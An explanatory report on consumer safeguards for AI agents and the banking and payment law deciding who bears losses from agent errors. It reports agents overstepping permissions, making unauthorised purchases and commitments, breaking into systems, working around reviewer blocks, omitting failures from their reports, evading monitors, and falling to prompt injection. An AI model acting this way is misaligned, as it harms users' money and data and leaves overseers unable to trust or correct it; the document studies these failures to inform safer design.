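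The same evidence puts less of a burden on users, because they have much less experience to learn from. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 errands, someone who gives it 100 errands a year would see one about once a century. A company with a million such users would have about 10,000 to learn from every year.

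## Which safeguards protect users, and how well

Engineers who design machinery first remove a known hazard if they can, then guard against what remains, and use warnings only for the danger that is still left. A paper shredder, for example, can have a slot too narrow for a finger, a switch that cuts the power when someone lifts the lid, and a label warning about neckties and long hair.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on the user. The narrow slot protects even a child who cannot read, but the label works only if someone notices, understands and remembers it. American product liability law is similar. According to the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a company generally has to design out a risk if it reasonably can, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough. Users may never see the warning, or may not be paying attention when it matters.

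The word "reasonably" matters because an operator cannot remove every chance that an agent will book the wrong Friday without also removing the booking feature. But if an agent that sorts photographs can delete them permanently, the operator could easily have it move them to a bin for 30 days instead. A warning that the agent "may delete files" would not make up for leaving out the bin, because the user would still lose the photographs.

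The most dependable designs for agents set limits in ordinary code. A confirmation screen offers some protection, but it shares much of a warning's weakness because it works only if the user reads it.

### Permissions, workspaces and spending limits

An agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot cancel a meeting, even if it misreads a request. The operator decides which permissions to request, but can choose only from those offered by the service that holds the data. If an email provider offers only full access, neither the operator nor the user can grant less. The developer blog Tenten recommends read-only access by default, separate grants for deleting things or sending messages, and short-lived credentials. A narrower credential would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and an expiring one would stop an agent from using a login in December that it was given in September.

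The alternative is to let the model work out where each permission ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of this with Dots, which run on Astra. In one, the agent's permissions or some other condition changed partway through a task. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit permission change.

The other test gave Dots a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. The agent exceeded its limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, as moderate and found no severe ones. The test doesn't show whether the rate would keep rising with more tasks, but someone who uses an agent for a year will give it far more than ten. Permissions that expire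 automatically therefore seem worth having even with a good model.

Permissions do nothing about mistakes within their scope. An agent with authority to buy one ticket can still buy the wrong one.

A separate workspace limits what an agent can reach by accident. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking a coding agent to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, then walking away from the computer. A few minutes later the agent opened a window in Willison's regular Firefox browser without being told to use a browser. It was only investigating the scrollbar, but many people's everyday browsers are signed in to their email, bank and shopping accounts.

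Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, which keeps it away from anything the user has not connected. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home would have to set up a separate account or machine for similar protection, and few beginners know how. A separate computer protects the user's files better than it protects other people. Alice's agent could have broken into the cloud provider's servers from any computer with an internet connection.

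Spending limits work whatever caused the error, as long as the payment company enforces them. Users need a monthly limit as well as a limit on each purchase, because 20 mistaken orders of $50 still cost $1,000.

A card limit applies only when money moves, so it does not stop an agent from promising a payment. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed in a message to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

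### Asking before acting

An operator can build a confirmation step into the code so that, for example, a payment tool will not run until the user taps a button. The operator can also instruct the model to ask before some actions, usually ones that are expensive, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. The coded step is more reliable but covers only the actions a programmer listed. An instruction can cover unexpected actions, such as promising to sponsor a conference, but the model may fail to apply it.

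OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview that would work under its user's direction and oversight. Despite OpenAI's assurances that it would ask for confirmation, Operator bought eggs for $31 without asking and, according to Joshi, then misreported their cost.

OpenAI has since measured how well a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to ask the user, works. It tested its models on realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales programs. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, but every task could be completed safely. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

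| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped most with purchases by the older model, cutting unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without the policy, so there was less to correct. Astra's data leaks rose slightly under the policy, possibly by chance. The policy may not have reduced them because an agent has no reason to ask about a disclosure it doesn't recognise as sensitive.

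These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they are not estimates for everyday use. They also measure bad outcomes, not how often the agents asked the user. The benefit in a real home depends on the user's answers, and approval fatigue makes those answers less careful.

A preview of the whole plan lets the user correct a mistake before it leads to others. It can also replace many small questions with one that people are more likely to read. But a plan leaves out whatever the agent decides later. A plan to "contact the organisers and ask about speaking slots" would have looked fine to Heyneman. A better preview would also have listed what the agent would not do, such as commit him to any payment, and the software would have had to ask him again before the agent did any of those things.

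### Backups, delays and undo

Confirmation protects users before an agent acts, and undo protects them afterward. Suppose agents are about to take 1,000 mistaken actions and ask users to confirm 900 of them. If users approve 80% of those requests, 720 mistakes go through, plus the 100 the agents didn't ask about, for a total of 820. Asking about all 1,000 would prevent only 20 more mistakes, because users would still approve 800.

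Suppose 500 of the 820 mistakes are reversible, and users notice 60% of those within a day. A one-day undo period would let users reverse 300 mistakes, leaving 520. If users had to turn the feature on and only one in ten did, they would reverse about 30. All these figures are invented.

| Safeguards | Mistakes that last |
|---|---|
| Agents ask about 900 actions | 820 |
| Agents ask about all 1,000 | 800 |
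| Agents ask about 900, and 10% of users switch on undo | 790 |
| Agents ask about 900, and everyone has undo by default | 520 |

Undo works well in this example because people often recognise a mistake more easily when they see its result than when they read a description beforehand. The benefit would be smaller if people who approve without reading also ignored the receipt. The operator can help by sending a short notice after each important action, with a button to undo it.

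The operator can build in a delay before actions that nobody can reverse. An agent's email could wait ten minutes before it is sent, and a large order could wait an hour. The delay protects only users who look in time to cancel, so it may do little at three in the morning. It also doesn't suit urgent tasks, such as booking a class that fills up within minutes of midnight.

Backups are useful only if they are out of the agent's reach, which those at PocketOS were not. Operators should also show users how to restore their data, because an agent's advice on this can be wrong, as Replit's was.

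An operator can let users undo changes to files it stores, but it needs a shop's cooperation to cancel an order, and nobody can take back a passport number after a stranger has read it. Permissions and confirmation therefore matter most for the harms that undo cannot reverse.

### A second model that checks the first

Some agents have a reviewer, a separate model that checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. A reviewer does not tire as users do, so it can check the sixtieth request as carefully as the first. Usually, only the operator or developer can install one.

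OpenAI reports that confirmation and automated review improved results for both Sol and Astra. On the company's internal test of computer use, according to Tenten, Auto-review reduced unintended behaviour by about four-fifths with Sol, from 22.0% to 4.3%, but by only a quarter with Astra, from 2.4% to 1.8%. A better model's remaining mistakes may be harder for another model to recognise, especially if both misunderstand the request in the same way.

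A reviewer can miss harmful actions or block harmless ones. OpenAI tested for misses in Dots by editing records of work Dots had done for OpenAI employees so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. It made 30 cases for each of six types of problem. The reviewer generally did well, but somewhat worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. Thirty cases give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer caught 27 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

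OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer would refuse ordinary work. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer blocks 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would block 90 harmful ones, miss 10 and block 999 harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 blocks would be mistakes. If each block produced a question for the user, the questions could cause the same fatigue the reviewer was meant to relieve.

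Blocking an action also protects users only if the agent doesn't get around the block. In 5% of test runs, Sol tried to get around Auto-review's refusal, usually by attempting much the same action again, while Astra never did. Both agents attempted workarounds more often when the obstacle was part of the environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of these runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations, without the product's other safeguards, but the trouble in Alice's case began with an obstacle of this kind.

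OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Such monitoring partly relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Consumers probably can't count on this system to catch ordinary errors, such as wrong hotel dates, because its most urgent alerts go to a security team that is unlikely to be looking for them.

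### Defences against prompt injection

An agent that browses the web is especially exposed to prompt injection because, as Anthropic explains, even an advertisement can carry an attack, and a misled agent could fill in forms or download files. Developers can train a model to resist these attacks, and operators can add screening software and require approval for risky actions. Users can do little except limit what an agent can access while it reads material from strangers.

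These defences have improved quickly. Joshi notes that 12% of injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's early computer-use agent. Anthropic later tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each setting. With Claude Sonnet 4, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 2.0% with improved safeguards. With Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the figures were 8.0% and 1.4%. Adding the safeguards to Sonnet reduced successful attacks more than switching to Opus without them.

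Attack success rates also depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter rate only to 57.1%. An attacker who can email an agent every day has many attempts, so the single-attempt rate may understate the risk.

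Newer models do much better. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. On a Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The tests of Opus and of OpenAI's models may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures do not reliably rank the models.

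Consumers have had trouble making such comparisons. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its latest Gemini models. OpenAI has published more since then.

OpenAI also tested Dots on email, where anyone can reach the user. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated messages, 166 of which were attacks meant to make it, for example, forward private mail or divert a payment. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If every attack were an independent test, this would suggest a success rate below about one in 5,500. But the attacks came from one automated system and arrived in batches. If only the 100 runs count as independent, the chance of at least one attack succeeding in a run could be as high as 3%.

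Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, which resolved these problems in the scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remain, but exploiting them typically requires a lot of preparation by the attacker and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

Other people's agents can also plant instructions. In another OpenAI test, an agent without internet access could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Permissions matter even with these improvements, because a successful attack can do much less damage if the agent can read email but cannot send messages or make payments.

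### Stop controls and activity logs

A stop control should end the conversation on the screen and cancel any background programs the agent has started, work it has delegated to other agents and tasks it has scheduled for later. The operator is best placed to build this control, which should also let the user revoke the agent's logins.

A stop button helps when a task goes wrong slowly, such as when an agent places a string of unwanted orders. Users can't press it in time to prevent a fast deletion like the one at PocketOS, or while they are asleep. Long tasks therefore also need automatic stopping points, such as a maximum running time or number of purchases.

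An activity log helps people find mistakes and prove what happened. The tools that carried out the actions should produce it, because the model's own account may be wrong. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol's final message omitted this 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Astra with the most time to reason.

A log also has to be readable. "Sent your passport number to Hotel A at 2:14 p.m." is more useful to a consumer than a page of code. The operator can keep the technical record for investigators and show users a short version with receipts. Neither version will help much if nobody looks at it, so the operator should alert users to unusual actions.

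### The Reasonable Agent Standard

In June 2026 Yao proposed turning several of these safeguards into a legal standard of care. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which their plans must fit together and each person must respond to what the other does. Yao does not claim that AI agents share plans in this full sense. Under the "Reasonable Agent Standard", an agent's design would instead have to enforce similar conditions through four commitments:

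- Before an action that is irreversible, financially or legally significant, or likely to affect a third party, the agent describes it and obtains approval. Spending caps and previews can support this.
- When someone might rely on the agent's recommendation for an important decision, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long or sensitive work, the agent periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The checks could include renewed permissions or an outside evaluator.
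- The company that controls the records keeps a tamper-evident log of instructions, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

Many coding agents already ask for approval before they edit files or run commands. Yao is concerned that these are technical events, while the action that matters legally may be a promise to pay or an accusation against a stranger. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a blog post attacking him personally after he rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly let it write blog posts and did not review this one.

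Users could relax the first commitment by choosing an autonomous mode. If the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, Yao would let a court reduce their compensation. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing damaging claims about someone. A court could also hold an incomplete log against the company.

To decide who is responsible, a court would look for the step where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether the agent's steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was a high-risk step that nobody had confirmed. Alice set a goal and the agent broke in to achieve it, but she had not authorised the break-in and the agent did not ask her first.

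Yao compares a user in this position to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would move to the developer or operator that failed to constrain the agent. If the agent instead adopted a new goal of its own, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for defective design.

The standard would let a court check whether a product has these features without judging the quality of a neural network. But a product could have all of them and still protect people badly. An agent that asks for approval sixty times a day would have the required confirmations, but its users might have stopped reading them. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmations, that displays of uncertainty may overload them, and that researchers need to test both. A court should therefore also ask for evidence that the safeguards reduce harm,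 such as the comparison of Astra with and without its confirmation policy.

None of the commitments expressly requires an undo period or a recoverable backup. This is a significant gap because these measures still help after a user has approved the wrong action.

### What caution costs

Every safeguard has a downside for the user, even if it is only lost time. If Alice's agent had waited for her approval at midnight, she might have lost her place in the class. Delaying every purchase by an hour would do little harm to grocery orders but could make the agent useless for buying concert tickets.

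Operators can reduce this drawback by matching the safeguard to the possible harm. They could let an agent reorder the same coffee within a monthly limit, require it to ask before buying from a new shop, and bar it from signing contracts. Alice could have authorised one booking in advance, up to a set price, and told the agent to stop if it could not open her document. She would have lost the class when the cloud service went down, a small loss compared with a break-in.

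When an agent has worked well for a while and a user is tempted to loosen its limits, the operator is in a better position to recommend a change because it sees far more purchases than any one user. Even if the operator recommends a change, a good record with groceries should justify loosening only the limits on groceries.

Limits should tighten again after an important change, such as a new model or tool. The operator should then ask the user again about any standing permission that could cause serious harm. After two days with Claude Fable 5, for example, Willison found it "relentlessly proactive". A user who had relaxed the settings for a more cautious model could be surprised by what such a replacement does.

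Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings. In an organisation, an administrator can choose the settings for them. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, access for large organisations was off by default when OpenAI launched Astra, and administrators could limit its websites, apps and uploads and decide when a person had to confirm an action. A consumer usually has no administrator, so the operator should choose defaults that are safe for someone who never changes them.

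### Notice, repair and redress

Since no set of safeguards will stop every mistake, operators also need to plan how to respond to mistakes. The operator should tell affected people as soon as it discovers the harm, because some repairs are possible only for a short time. For example, a hotel may cancel a wrong booking within an hour but not the next day. A useful notice explains in ordinary language what the agent did, whose data or money it affected, and what the person can do now.

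People other than the user also need to be told when an agent's action affects them. Without notice, the person who lost a place on Andrew Bird's gym waiting list might not have known why. EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk. That duty would often not cover a cancelled reservation or a false message to a neighbour, although the person affected has just as much need to know.

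Repair means putting things back as far as possible. The operator can pause the agent, preserve its log, restore files and help cancel orders. If the agent sent a false message, somebody should send a correction to everyone who received it. At Bird's gym, for example, a staff member would have had to restore the other customer's place. These steps should begin before the companies settle who was at fault, because delay may make the damage worse.

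Redress compensates users for harm that cannot be undone, such as lost earnings or a missed flight. An apology and a month's free subscription are inadequate for someone who has lost $2,000. Yao acknowledges that even when the responsible company is identified, it may be unable to pay, and suggests that strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds could help in such cases. For small losses, the operator could offer a simple claims process that does not require users to explain how the agent failed.

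The operator should also look for other users with the same problem. If one user reports that an agent paid twice after a payment service timed out, the operator can search its records for similar double payments and refund them all, including those nobody has noticed.

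## Who pays when an agent spends a user's money

Under OpenAI's terms, Dots users must raise payment problems with their bank or payment provider. In autumn 2026, several of the largest American banks changed their terms so that customers bear such losses. Someone whose agent pays the wrong person may therefore have agreed to bear the loss under both sets of terms. Whether the banks' terms are enforceable depends on consumer laws that date mostly from the 1970s.

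### New terms at the banks

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that unvetted AI agents were getting into customers' accounts, and that banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were racing to contain the risk. Five days later, Bank of America warned its customers not to give agents their login details, and JPMorgan Chase barred third parties from logging in with a customer's details. According to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, JPMorgan customers who let an outside AI in anyway accept all the losses, even when the agent does something they did not intend.

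Under the agreement Citi changed in mid-November, customers bear the loss even if an attacker hacks their AI tool or the tool leaks their login details. These terms do not apply to Citi's own agents. PNC revised its terms in the same week. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC restricted transfers and payments by AI systems it has not authorised.

Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). As Colliander explains, the bank accepts no duty to check what an agent is allowed to do, and the customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its authority. Customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence of the withdrawal, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until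 the bank receives their notice. Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses milder wording, saying that an agent's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and does not mention the evidence requirement.

Much of this extends the bank's existing rule for people to software. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) said that a customer who gave another person access to an account authorised all of that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law provided otherwise. That rule is easier to defend for a brother, whom the customer has known for years and can ask what he did with the money, than for an agent she may have installed last week. The agreement also required binding arbitration for most disputes and waived class actions, so a customer contesting a $200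 loss would probably have to do it alone.

### Why the banks do not want the loss

A Wells Fargo spokesperson told the trade newspaper American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when they do. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent's payments from the customer's. If each company is responsible for what it controls, this is a good reason not to blame the bank for an agent's misreading.

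But the bank could learn exactly when a customer ended an agent's permission if it gave the agent its own login, with a spending limit and a button to revoke it. The May agreement describes similar tools that let customers limit what a human delegate can do in an account.

The banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. An agent that moves its user's money to the account with the best savings rate would force banks to pay more interest on deposits they now get cheaply. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out external agents while building their own. Citi's exemption for its own agents fits this explanation, but it also fits the security argument, because Citi can test and monitor software it runs itself.

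Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear the losses directly, The Korea Daily reports. The banks' new terms instead leave the loss with the customer, who then has to recover it from an AI company whose terms make users responsible for what their agents do. Meta's return guarantee on some Muse purchases meets a small part of Demchak's demand.

Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute, but states have been more active. The federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). A New York enforcement attorney said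 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). Demchak takes a similar position, but no rule yet requires providers to bear the loss.

### When a payment counts as unauthorised

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. For debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account, the main law is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

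A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of finding out loses at most $50. One who reports later can lose up to $500. If a customer has not reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the customer can lose everything a thief takes after those 60 days, if a report would have prevented it.

Suppose a thief steals a bank password on Monday and the customer notices the same day. The thief takes $200 on Monday and $900 on Thursday. If the customer reports the theft by Wednesday, they can lose at most $50. If they wait until Friday, they could lose $500.

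The bank cannot raise these limits even if the customer was careless, for example by writing a PIN on the card. If the customer and the bank disagree about whether a transfer was authorised, the bank must prove that it was. It generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The Act also prohibits any agreement that waives the consumer's rights, so a bank cannot use its terms to redefine an unauthorised transfer as authorised.

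However, the regulation has an exception that could cover most agents. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or password to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary applies the exception to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is fully liable for what such a person spends before the bank receives notice.

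#### Whether an agent is a "person"

Regulation E counts only human beings and organisations as persons, so a customer might argue that the exception cannot apply to an AI agent. The bank has two good replies. The first is that a user who stores a password in Muse has given it to Meta, which is an organisation. The second is that if the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer personally, just as someone who sets up a monthly payment makes each payment, so the transfer was not unauthorised. In an ordinary case of overreach, the customer seems to lose under either reply.

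Colliander notes that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an agent counts as someone the customer gave access to. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

#### Telling the bank to stop

The exception is why Wells Fargo cares so much about revocation. Customers remain liable for a delegate until they notify the bank. A user who removes a bank account in the agent's settings may reasonably think that is enough, but under Regulation E they also have to tell the bank.

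Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if a customer does everything right and can prove that they ordered the agent to stop, but it carries on by itself. If the customer has told the bank, later transfers are fairly clearly unauthorised under Regulation E, and the bank bears nearly all of the loss. The regulation requires notice but not proof that the customer switched off the agent, so a bank that rejected a claim only because the customer had not saved a screenshot of doing so would probably be asking for more than the law allows.

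#### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits cardholders' liability for unauthorised use to $50, however late they report it. An agreement with the card company can only lower this limit. Use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's behaviour makes it reasonable for others to think the cardholder allowed the purchase.

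Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a cardholder can be liable for purchases that break a spending limit the seller didn't know about. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its credit card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no way to know about the restriction. A shop that receives an order from an AI agent with a valid card is in much the same position as those sellers.

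Credit card users, unlike debit card users, also have the right to dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and to withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. They must write to the company within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge.

### A wrong item, a broken limit and a hijacked agent

The table shows how these rules apply to purchases and transfers by an agent that has the user's card or login. No court has ruled on agents, so it lists only the most likely results.

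| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong item | User pays unless the shop takes it back | User pays, but may be able to dispute goods they refused to accept |
| The agent spent $90 despite a $30 limit | User pays | User probably pays |
| A planted instruction made the agent reveal the login or card number, and a thief used it | Bank pays all but $50 if the user reports it in time | Card company pays all but $50 |
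| A planted instruction made the agent send the money itself | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user has a better argument |

A user who asks an agent to buy a blue kettle and gets a red one has still authorised a purchase. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the user cannot claim that the shop broke the agreement. The user might refuse the delivery and dispute a credit card charge because they never accepted the kettle, but state law determines what counts as acceptance. This would not help with a ticket for the wrong Friday, because there is nothing to send back. The shop's returns policy will often help the user more than either regulation.

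The law seems least fair to the user when an agent breaks a spending limit, because the user took the precaution that companies recommend. A limit given only in the user's instructions to the agent does not bind the bank. A $30 limit on the card itself would have stopped the $90 payment. The one-time card numbers that Muse uses would also have stopped it, if Stripe issued each number for no more than the amount the user had approved.

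When an agent is hijacked, who bears the loss depends largely on who makes the payment. A planted instruction might trick the agent into sending the user's password to a thief, who then empties the account. The user never gave the thief the password, and under the official commentary, transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud are unauthorised. Citi's clause about hacked agents is therefore probably unenforceable against that customer, at least for transfers that Regulation E covers.

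If the agent makes the payment itself, the bank can argue that the payment came from software the customer had chosen to trust. The customer can reply that it was the attacker who started the transfer. The commentary on credit cards helps the customer more, because it also treats a transaction as unauthorised if somebody "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which arguably covers planting the instruction. The commentary on Regulation E has no equivalent wording, so the result could depend on which card the customer had connected.

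A user choosing how to pay should generally prefer a credit card with a low limit to a debit card or a bank login. The user can withhold payment for a credit card charge while disputing it, whereas a wrong debit payment may leave the account short when the rent is due.

### Consent in Europe and Britain

Under European and British payment law, who pays also depends mainly on whether the payment was authorised. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank must usually refund the money by the end of the next business day. After a loss or theft, the payer may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK.

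Under European law, a payer who is grossly negligent with their security details can be liable for the whole loss. A bank could argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent. An American bank could not use that argument to raise a customer's liability under Regulation E. But European law makes it harder for a bank to win by relying on its records, because a record that somebody used the correct login and security code does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

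Banks there must also ask for two forms of identification for many online payments, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent often has to hand over to its user for this approval. The user would notice the $90 purchase if they read the amount, but if they approved it without reading, they would find it hard to deny having consented.

Consumer law offers more useful protection for most goods bought online. Buyers in the EU and the UK generally have 14 days to cancel without giving a reason, so someone whose agent bought the wrong kettle can return it without proving anything about the agent. This right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates. Britain's reimbursement rules for bank transfer scams protect people deceived by a fraudster, but it is unclear whether the rules would cover someone whose agent was deceived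 instead.

### The shirt nobody asked to buy

The rules depend on establishing what the user allowed, which can be difficult even when everyone is honest. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a Fortune article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one.

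When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects this charge to the task of finding a shirt without buying it. The retailer can't rule out that the user later told the agent to buy it.

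Matching the records is hard because each company identifies the parties differently. The retailer may recognise the AI company but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use another label for the same customer. The agent may also be relying on permission the user gave weeks earlier. Many websites issue an access token, a piece of data that software presents in place of a password. If the user once allowed the agent to shop at a store, the token may still work at the checkout later, when the user wants the agent only to search. The retailer can see that the token is valid, but only the AI company has the user's instruction not to buy.

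Luitel proposes that the AI company turn the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as searching for 15 minutes, buying nothing, and not passing purchasing power to another agent. The user would check these limits before the agent started. The company would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, and systems would check the limits before each action. The companies' records would refer to the same task, and anyone could detect later changes to them. Warner's AI AGENT Act would require records of an agent's actions, but it does not expressly require a chain of records across all the companies involved.

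Such a system would protect the user best by stopping the order, because the retailer would see that the task did not include a purchase. It would also protect retailers from customers who change their minds about a shirt and then claim they never wanted it.

Proving the instruction would not necessarily get the money back. If the agent used a debit card the user had given it, Regulation E's exception depends on who had the card and whether the user had warned the bank, not on what the user told the agent about shirts. With a credit card, the user could argue that the commentary on excessive spending covers only people the cardholder has allowed to buy something, and that this agent had permission only to look. The card company would probably reply that the stored card gave the agent apparent authority. The record would be most useful in a claim against the AI company, whose software did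 the opposite of what the user asked, but few people would pursue that claim over a $28 shirt.

### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to give shops, payment companies and AI companies a common record of what a user approved. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on digital signatures. A device signs a document with a secret key, and others can check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has changed the document since.

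In the protocol's original design, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

1. The user asks the agent for a shirt under $30, and the agent searches.
2. The shop prepares a basket showing the shirt, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it. The signature commits the shop to those terms.
3. The user sees the basket on a trusted screen and approves it. The user's device signs it, which creates a "cart mandate", a record of exactly what the user agreed to buy.
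4. A separate "payment mandate" goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the user was present.
5. The bank approves or refuses the payment, and the signed records remain available in case of a dispute.

If the user will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance. It contains the agent's plain-language restatement of the request, along with conditions such as which shops or products are allowed, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the permission expires. The agent can then buy something that meets the conditions without asking again, although the shop can require the user to return and confirm.

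#### What the signatures prove

A signed basket is good evidence that the user's device approved a particular shirt at a particular price, and that the shop offered it on those terms. If the shop charges $38 for a basket signed at $28, the records will show it. With an intent mandate, investigators can compare a purchase with the user's written limits. Payment companies can make the same check before the money moves and block a $90 purchase under a $30 mandate.

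The payment mandate would also give banks some of the information that Wells Fargo says it lacks.

#### What they leave open

A signature shows that someone approved the purchase on the user's device but not that they understood it. Most paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, and a shopper could likewise sign for an item in the wrong size. A child with a parent's unlocked phone might also be able to sign.

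The agent's restatement can be wrong too. If a user asks for "something smart for my father's birthday, about $30", the agent might write "men's shirt, up to $35, by Friday". If the birthday is on Thursday, the user may sign without noticing that the deadline is a day late. The record will show that the agent followed the mandate, and the agent's misreading will look like the user's choice. Keeping the user's own words next to the restatement would at least preserve evidence of the mistake.

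Conditions can also be incomplete, for instance if they limit the price of each purchase but not the total spent. And an attacker's planted instruction could steer the agent towards one seller's poor-quality shirt, which the user then approves in good faith with a genuine signature.

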